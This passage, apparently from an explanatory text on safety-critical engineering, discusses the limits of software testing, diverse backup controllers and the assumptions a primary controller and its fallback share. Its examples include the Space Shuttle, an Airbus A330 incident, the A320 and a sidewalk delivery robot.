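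Testing has limits too. Humphrey and Price estimated that testing every combination of branches in the Shuttle's primary software would take more than 10,000 years of computer time. NASA had expected to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because errors continued to turn up even when developers changed little. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 of China Airlines lost all three primary flight-control computers almost simultaneously at touchdown. Their software had by then been used on more than 8.7 million flights without a known case of this failure. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic braking, but the crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

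The manual brakes worked because they did not need those computers, and they were far simpler than a second set of flight-control software. Airbus also did not treat diversity as a reason to verify less on the A320, and developed all four programs to the strictest civil standard of the time. A sensible order of spending is to verify the primary as well as its complexity allows, test the assumptions that both controllers need, and then build a simple fallback that avoids the most doubtful of them. A complete second version of the primary is usually the worst value, as NASA concluded for the Shuttle.

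### What the two controllers have to share

The two controllers control the same plant, however different they are. The AGS could calculate its own route to orbit, but it had to fly there with the lunar module's engines and remaining fuel. In a car, a second brake circuit protects against a leak in the first, but both circuits stop the car through the same tyres.

Designers can sometimes add a different actuator. The A320 has a mechanical backup that lets pilots move the horizontal stabiliser and the rudder without the flight-control computers. A drone could carry a parachute in case its rotors fail. But the stabiliser needs enough airflow to work, and the parachute needs enough height to open. The parachute also adds weight on every flight and could open by accident. A second means of stopping that does not depend on the tyres may be hard to justify for a 40-kilogram robot on a pavement.

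Engineers can make the remaining shared assumptions true more often by restricting when and where the system operates. The delivery company could keep its robots indoors on frosty mornings, or limit them to 1 metre per second. At that speed, a robot with half its normal braking needs 0.7 metres to stop, including the delay, and it still hands over to the fallback at 1.6 metres.
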